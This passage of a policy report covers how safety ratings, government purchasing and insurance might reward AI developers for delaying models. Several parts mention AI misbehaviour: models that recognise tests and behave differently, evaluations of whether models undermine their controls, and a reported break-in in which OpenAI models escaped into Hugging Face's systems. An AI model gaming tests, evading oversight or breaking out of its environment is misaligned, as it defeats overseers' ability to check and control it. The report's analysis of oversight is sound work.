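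The companies' requests are evidence against the stronger form of the theory. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that month that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs. Neither company would need its rivals to wait if staff, customers and the press already rewarded it enough for waiting alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages.

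### The critics' case

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

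Their main objection is to the fourth premise. Amodei concedes that leading the field also accelerates it, but believes a leader can do more to pull others towards better practices. He also accepts that the strategy works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic could set an example without being first. He adds that even the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is "woefully inadequate".

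The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much the faster race raises it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the example cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, but the faster race leaves less time for safety research and adds three percentage points. The risk would then be 11%, and the world would be worse off. If the faster race adds only one point, the strategy helps. Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked for other developers if it didn't exist, so the extra speed is less than its whole contribution to the field, but how much less is unknown.

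Other critics think the delays are too short. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said after Astra's delay that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; a delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

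The delay looks smaller when measured against the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic is delaying only one training run, but even if it stopped all work for six weeks and kept that pace for the other 46, it would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

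Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one, but Anthropic will begin with a wait of 14 days.

Some people suspect that the developers had commercial motives. OpenAI talked about slowing down when it lacked the computing power to serve new subscribers. Anthropic announced its delay in an essay soon after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and in that essay it also asked for laws that would bind its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

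A delay can still be worthwhile if its motive is commercial, since rewards are meant to influence companies that want to make money. It matters more whether the company would have waited anyway. A developer short of computing power loses little by postponing a launch, so rewarding that delay would not change its behavior.

### Applying the five tests

The restraint with Mythos is easy to see, because the model was finished and the public knew they could not buy it. A delay in pretraining is much harder to check, because outsiders have mainly Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. Embedded evaluators could confirm the original schedule and report whether the company used the time as it promised.

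Whether the reward is large enough depends on where it comes from. Anthropic's offering price of $83 implies that it sold about 976 million shares, and a rise of $14.57 made those shares alone worth some $14 billion more. If the delay caused even 2% of that gain, its contribution would exceed the $200 million shortfall in the worked example. But the gain belongs to shareholders, and Anthropic benefits only indirectly, such as when it sells more shares or uses them to pay staff. Keeping researchers helps the company directly and could plausibly cover the cost of a short delay, but that benefit doesn't grow with each extra week of delay.

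Investors, like customers, have little reason to pay for third parties' safety. Shareholders will reward a delay that protects future profits by preventing a ruinous accident or a harsh law, but they will probably punish one that protects only third parties. Staff are an exception because some chose their employer out of concern for the public and can leave if it disappoints them.

These rewards do arrive quickly. Shares respond on the day, and a worried researcher may decide within weeks to stay.

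These rewards are also easy to game. Anthropic chose the length of its delay and will decide for itself in January whether it has done enough. But a stricter promise can discourage a developer from acknowledging danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pledge Anthropic dropped in February gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Investors can also withdraw their reward at any time by selling their shares, even after Anthropic has lost six weeks to the delay.

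## Safety ratings and buyers' conditions for AI

Customers and investors can reward a cautious developer only if they can tell it from a careless one. Car buyers can compare crash-test grades, and several organisations now publish similar ratings for AI.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

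The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two domains most closely related to restraint. Safety frameworks are a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and existential safety covers its preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Previous overall grade | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
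| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Letter grades hide how close scores are, as they do for cars. OpenAI fell to a C with a score of 2.28, though 2.3 would have kept it at a C+. The institute also has to trust companies' reports about themselves, and it can't always tell whether a company has poor practices or is withholding information.

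None of the 37 indicators directly scores a company for delaying or limiting a release, though a company can gain credit for promising to stop. The closest indicators cover whether a company has set danger thresholds that trigger a response, and whether it has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this.

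The index less clearly rewards a company for holding something back. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for about two months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The index's list of Anthropic's achievements includes the company's framework, testing and openness, but not the decision to withhold Mythos. Several indicators also assess only a company's current flagship model, so a developer that launches a safer model three months late gets the same marks as one that launches it on time.

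Other ratings test the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents.

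FAR.AI's test is the closest to a crash test, because it puts every model through the same conditions and gives the result in dollars. But it measures care rather than restraint, since a developer can improve its position by strengthening its safeguards before or after launch.

### Whether anyone acts on the grades

The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies. So far, there is little sign of much pressure from customers, investors or insurers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the index to business readers as a way to think about suppliers, but warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. This advice doesn't show that any buyers switched suppliers.

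Investors have not obviously cared about the grades either. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, a month after the previous edition gave it a D. It might have got better terms with a C, but nobody has measured that. Duong and Scott estimated how much the Top Safety Pick award adds to sales, but nobody seems to have done the same for an AI developer's grade. No insurer appears to have tied a premium to the index.

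The companies take some notice of the ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and these are at least as likely as the ratings to explain why it published the framework.

### Why AI is harder to rate than a car

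The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) can repeat its crash tests and check the grades against thousands of road deaths a year. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, and no record of such catastrophes to check a test's results against. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access.

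A car's frame also crumples the same way in a laboratory as on the road, but some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. A thousand tests would then reveal about one violation instead of ten.

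Volkswagen did something similar on purpose, with software that detected official tests and reduced its diesel cars' emissions during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to study how a model behaves during real work inside the company, which an outsider can't do from a public website.

Testing the finished model also comes too late for some dangers, because a model may do its worst damage inside the company, before there is a product to rate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before launch could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved were much earlier in development.

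### Who pays the tester

Car buyers mostly want to protect themselves, but a rogue AI model might attack a company that never bought it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this risk to third parties makes it dangerous to let developers choose and pay their certifiers, as several American proposals would. A developer could shop for the most lenient certifier, much as sellers of mortgage securities shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

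Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of electrical products and whose fees come from the manufacturers. Weil thinks UL's history counts against their case. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest results because they would have to pay if bad wiring burned down a building. UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to those insurers. Weil argues that manufacturers can pay for the tests today without corrupting them because the people who buy a toaster are the ones at risk of electrocution, so they insist on a mark they can trust.

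The same reasoning explains why IIHS rates cars on how well they avoid pedestrians. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when a customer's car hits somebody.

Defenders of private certification reply that a government could license certifiers and shut down the lenient ones. Weil answers that a government able to tell which certifiers are lenient would hardly need to outsource the work. This is a good objection to relying on certifiers alone, but UL's history doesn't prove that insurers would do better with AI. Buildings burned often enough for insurers to learn whether UL's tests were any good, and Weil's essay doesn't compare UL's accuracy before and after manufacturers began paying UL. Weil also accepts that in a catastrophe too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

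Anthropic already faces the problem of who pays the evaluator. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture would risk both its fee and its relationship with a supplier if it published a damaging report.

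METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is an exception because it took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, only free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors don't lose money when an evaluator is wrong, but they have no reason to want a lenient result. METR still depends on developers for access.

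### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their findings. However, Anthropic can require them to remove confidential details.

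For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose this and listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't check most of its reasoning.

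METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which suggests that it does not simply try to please the company. In May METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the published version. In November it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

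OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
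- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence that is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

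Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR, saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

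These arrangements could supply evidence for a rating, but they don't yet amount to one. A rating requires evaluators to ask the same questions and have similar access at every company, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI are examining different things under different rules. The closest to this is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, which may make common access easier to arrange.

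Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, suggests how inspections could lead to a financial reward. American examiners score each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, management and other qualities. The scores are confidential, but they help determine what many banks pay for deposit insurance. A similar score could affect an AI developer's costs without revealing its secrets to rivals, provided someone with money at stake received the score.

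### Could a rating pay for a delay?

No current rating draws on embedded evaluators' records of planned launch dates and the test results that changed them. A rating that did could reward restraint. It would be harder to game than one based on pledges, and it would avoid the problem GovAI identified, that a strict pledge discourages a developer from admitting danger.

A good safety rating earns a firm money only if customers will pay for the added safety, and they have little reason to pay for a lower risk of a pandemic or of an attack on somebody else's network.

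The reward would probably also be too small. Suppose a top grade raised sales by 11%, as the Top Safety Pick award did for cars. The developer in the worked example earns $50 million a week, so it would gain $5.5 million a week and need 36 weeks to cover its $200 million shortfall. A competitor will usually have released a better model by then. If the grade applied to the whole company, as in the AI Safety Index, the gain could extend to its other products and later models. But a rival could earn the same grade by adding safeguards without waiting.

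Timing is a further weakness. The index comes out twice a year, so a six-week delay can begin and end between editions.

### How the US government buys AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the main rules for federal purchases of AI in two memoranda of April 2025. Agencies should encourage competition, favour American products and avoid depending on one supplier. They must test a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps decide who receives benefits, before using it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements. Suppliers may not train their models on the government's non-public data without consent.

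In December 2025, a third memorandum carried out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI" by requiring language models to be truthful and politically neutral. A careless supplier can lose a sale under these rules, but they don't offer developers any payment for releasing a model later or to fewer people. Recent prices would leave little room for such a payment anyway. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1, presumably to win later business.

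One proposal would penalise restraint. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which once ordered cars with airbags from Ford, published a draft contract clause that would require suppliers to license their AI for "any lawful government purpose". It would also stop a model from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

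The draft followed a dispute over this question. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits, and Amodei refused.

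Anthropic showed restraint, since it could lawfully have sold its model for those uses, but this restraint limited how one customer used the model and didn't delay anything.

The penalties went beyond the lost contract. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, under powers meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. He said at first that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal notice in March covered only the use of its models in Defense Department contracts.

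The department argued that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a private company should not have a veto. A commander also needs to know that a supplier's objection won't make a tool unavailable during an operation. Officials said the department did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance, which they considered illegal, or to remove human control from weapons.

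Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select targets on their own. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anybody. Amodei pointed out that the department was threatening both to exclude Anthropic as a security risk and to compel it to supply its product as essential to national security.

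Both sides had a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. The department had a much stronger case for refusing to renew the contract than for the designation, because it could have bought from another supplier without treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war. These interim rulings let the department keep Anthropic out of its contracts while other agencies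 could use its products. In September Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary AI accord, but this isn't a purchasing agreement.

Rivals took the business. xAI had already accepted the department's terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Google reportedly agreed to a similar lawful-use clause in April. At the time of the deadline, Anthropic shared the highest grade in the AI Safety Index and xAI had a D, so the department's choices did not follow the ratings.

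The contract was small for Anthropic. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue of $14 billion that February. The designation was a greater threat because it gave contractors and other customers a reason to leave. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

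The dispute also showed that neither a supplier nor an outside rater can confirm that limits on use work if the supplier can't see what its customer does. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei was later asked about a strike on Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's model, but that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

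### Buyers that accept a supplier's limits

Buyers favour some limits, mostly ones that protect themselves. An American hospital normally can't give a company patient records unless the company signs an agreement restricting what it does with them, so an AI developer that refuses loses the sale. Banks make similar demands about their customers' data. These conditions reward care with the buyer's information but leave the developer free to sell the same model to anyone else.

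It is hard to find a clear case of a government, bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier because it had delayed a model. The bank JPMorgan Chase was among the first organisations to receive Mythos when Anthropic withheld it from the public, but the bank wanted the model's ability to find security flaws, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. Early access to a model that rivals and attackers lack may well be worth paying for. British officials reportedly courted Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, but they hoped to attract a valuable employer to expand in London, which is different from buying its product because of its limits.

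### What a purchasing reward would need

A buyer can see restraint more easily than a rating body can, because it can demand launch plans and test results before signing a contract. The Defense Department already inspects charter airlines before contracting with them. A buyer can also reward restraint promptly, by committing to an order before the developer decides whether to delay a launch.

A bigger difficulty is how large the order would have to be. To cover the $200 million shortfall in the worked example, a government would have to pay a 20% premium on a $1 billion purchase. Keeping an order open during the delay would cost less, but would help only with the sales the government controls.

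A government has more reason than a private buyer to pay for the safety of third parties, but the agency that signs the contract may have other priorities. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to set fewer limits, even though some of the company's limits were meant to protect American citizens. A health department or a national cybersecurity agency might be more willing to pay for a delay, because its job is to prevent harm to the public.

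The buyer could also cancel the contract. Federal contracts usually let an agency cancel for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the supplier's expected profit. A contract meant to reward waiting would need a cancellation fee at least equal to the cost of waiting, owed even if a new administration disliked the developer's policies.

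## Insurance for frontier AI developers

An insurer has a steadier reason than a government agency to reward restraint, because the insurer pays less in claims when there are fewer accidents. But it has this reason only for accidents it covers, and insurers cover very little of the harm a frontier AI model could cause.

### Insurers withdraw and specialists move in

Many American companies hold liability policies written before generative AI came into wide use. These policies generally cover harm involving AI because they don't exclude it. Insurers are now trying to add exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, issued AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI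 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Some exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a lawsuit just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used. AIG obtained permission to use AI exclusions but has no current plans to do so. Kenneth Abraham, who doubts that insurers regulate firms well, and his fellow law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about uninsurable AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for computer break-ins.

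That market is small but growing. Munich Re pays out if an AI tool falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover for inaccurate output and breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million if the customer meets AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents. Outside testers check each agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a policyholder in February 2026.

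AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent's safeguards, and a company has to pass its tests to get insurance. This rewards care much as a discount for fuel-tank sensors does. However, a company that launches six months later with the same safeguards gets the same certificate.

### Users' mistakes and developers' disasters

Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI from losses such as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost because of a mistake by its chatbot. Insuring an airline against such mistakes has little effect on when a developer releases its next frontier model. It could even increase the profit a developer gives up by holding back a model, because customers who can insure themselves against AI's errors will probably buy more AI.

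CSIS wants insurance to encourage AI adoption. It argues that clear safety standards would let insurers charge careful businesses less, making AI both safer and more attractive to buy. It contrasts American exclusions with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other technologies. Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit, sponsored the research, and one of the paper's main recommendations, licensing private verifiers, is an idea Fathom developed. Insurance designed to speed up adoption gives a developer no reason to hold back a model that could harm people who never bought it, though safer use and faster adoption may well go together for an airline's chatbot.

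Developers have found little cover for harm on that scale. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, although Semafor reported that the figure was disputed. By contrast, a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity (the money they will commit to one type of risk) for companies that supply frontier models.

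Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can put money aside for claims, but unless it passes the risk on to other insurers, the developer still bears the whole loss and no outsider has a financial reason to inspect it.

Developers also limit what they owe through their contracts. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Those terms don't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing to strengthen the AI community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper in September.

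### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described its own insurance problem in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The risk section runs to more than 90 pages, about a third of the document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its warnings the most extreme in the history of share offerings.

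Anthropic warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

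The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit. These are dangerous for a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers, because one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) highlights these indemnities, the rising cost of insuring the company's directors, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

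These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Investors can sue over risks that a company omits from its prospectus, so lawyers include almost everything. The statement about insurers' capacity is more informative, because it matches what Aon said about the market. Anthropic also told investors that delaying or restricting a release could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers. It did not mention any insurance saving that might offset this.

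### Trout's case for a compulsory mutual

Trout proposes to create the missing cover by law. Trout first argues that a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of liability deters it too little. Anthropic's finances only partly support this. It had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the worked example, a developer with that much to lose would save $1.31 billion in expected liability by waiting. This is more than the $700 million cost of waiting, so it would wait without a reward.

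But Anthropic is much bigger than the developer in the example. It took in about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026, while the developer in the example makes a weekly profit of $50 million. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing. A richer company has more to lose from a disaster, but usually also more to lose from a delay. Trout's premise is strongest for disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which no developer could pay for from its cash.

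Trout next assumes that developers are in a race for market share that could decide whether they survive, so they spend too much on capabilities and too little on safety. Anthropic's prospectus supports this too. Mills reports that in it the company ties its success to having the best models and admits that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability" to make them safe. A compulsory premium would make every developer pay for its own carelessness, but it would not make winning the race any less valuable.

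The case for insurance is stronger because safety research helps rivals as well as the company that pays for it. Trout, in a shorter version of the argument written for LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. An insurer covering every developer could therefore fund research that none of them would pay for alone, much as car insurers fund crash tests.

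Trout also worries about overconfident founders and about the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member can decide for everyone. If five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases it. An insurer that reviewed all five could apply the same standard to each.

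Trout concludes that the best insurer would be a specialist with no competitors, ideally a mutual owned by the few companies it covers. This combines the kinds of insurer that Trout found most effective in other industries, and its inspectors could learn the technology in depth. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form by itself, and wants a compulsory scheme with three features:

- It would be narrow, covering catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Routine copyright or privacy claims would otherwise take up much of the insurer's time.
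- It would be deep, with limits high enough to give the insurer a serious stake in preventing a disaster.
- It would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, since they would then be inspecting themselves.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a proposal to make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes, which could lead them to form a mutual voluntarily to insure each other. Many of the largest American law firms own mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance. The nuclear industry is a less encouraging precedent, because shared liability had little effect on how plant owners policed each other until after Three Mile Island.

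Trout developed the idea with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in September 2026. They propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, fund shared research and have developers review each other's incidents. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts establishing what went wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, a mutual could have sent engineers from other developers to find out how the models escaped.

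All three authors work for AIUC, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic about what an insurer could see and price.

A mutual of AI developers would also have unusually few members. If each of five members had a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion loss, together they would need to contribute $5 billion a year to cover the expected losses, and one disaster would use up 20 years of contributions. The mutual could still inspect its members and share moderate losses, but it would need outside money to cover the worst case.

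### Catastrophe bonds and hypothetical quotes

Bond investors could supply some of that money. Under a catastrophe bond, they put cash into a separate account for a few years and receive interest, plus an extra payment for taking the risk. If a disaster defined in the contract happens, the account pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get it back. Insurers mainly use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

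In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose such bonds for AI disasters that ordinary insurers can't cover, with a surcharge for developers that have weaker safety practices. Suppose a careful developer pays investors 5% a year on a $1 billion bond and a careless one pays 8%, or $30 million more each year. If delaying a release until it had passed further tests spared a developer the whole surcharge for a year, the developer would need about $6.7 billion of bonds for the saving to cover the $200 million shortfall in the worked example.

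The bond's money would be in place before a disaster, so victims wouldn't depend on the developer or its insurer staying solvent. But investors who hold dozens of bonds won't inspect an AI laboratory themselves, so somebody would have to score each developer's safety, which raises the same difficulties as rating AI. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little connection with the stock market, whereas an AI disaster could wipe out the bond and crash technology shares on the same day.

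The contract would also have to define an AI disaster precisely. After a Russian cyberattack called NotPetya spread around the world in 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because its policies excluded acts of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until a settlement in January 2024. Lawyers could argue for just as long over whether an AI model or a criminal using it had caused a power failure.

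Insurers could also price hypothetical disasters without covering them. A government might ask ten insurers what they would charge to cover $10 billion of damage from a runaway AI agent if a developer released its model today, and what they would charge if it spent three more months on security first. The difference between the two quotes would estimate what the delay was worth. But an insurer that isn't taking on the risk loses nothing by guessing badly. Requiring each insurer to cover a small share of the risk at its quoted price would give it a reason to be accurate.

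### What cyber insurers failed to learn

The main evidence against relying on AI insurers comes from cyber insurance, which covers damage from hacking and data theft. Companies have bought it since the late 1990s, so insurers have had plenty of time to learn which precautions work. In a 2025 study of the lessons for AI, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing companies for ransoms, they may also have helped finance the criminals.

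Insurers often relied on questionnaires instead of inspections. A company applying for cover would typically describe its own security, and the insurer had little way to check the answers. The insurer Travelers learned only after a ransomware attack in 2022 that a manufacturer was not using the login protection it had declared.

Insurers also missed the chance to learn from cyberattacks. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often took charge after an attack and discouraged investigators from writing down its causes, in case someone suing the company obtained the report. This protected the company in court but left its insurer unable to tell which precautions had failed. An AI developer facing billions of dollars in claims would have at least as much reason to avoid a written record.

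CSIS accepts most of this criticism, but takes it as a reason to build better institutions first. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff also want standard incident reporting, but would make it compulsory. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that their safety is checked by someone who would lose money by getting it wrong.

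Trout's design avoids some of the conditions that made cyber insurers ineffective. A monopoly insurer doesn't have to relax its standards to keep customers, and an insurer with five large members can send engineers to each of them, which would be too expensive to do for thousands of small businesses. These are good reasons to expect closer inspection, but not evidence that the inspectors would know what to look for.

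### Too little data and too many claims at once

Insurers normally set prices using past claims. Nuclear insurers began with little accident data, but Reddy points out that reactor designs changed slowly and could fail only in certain physical ways. Frontier models change every few months, and a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

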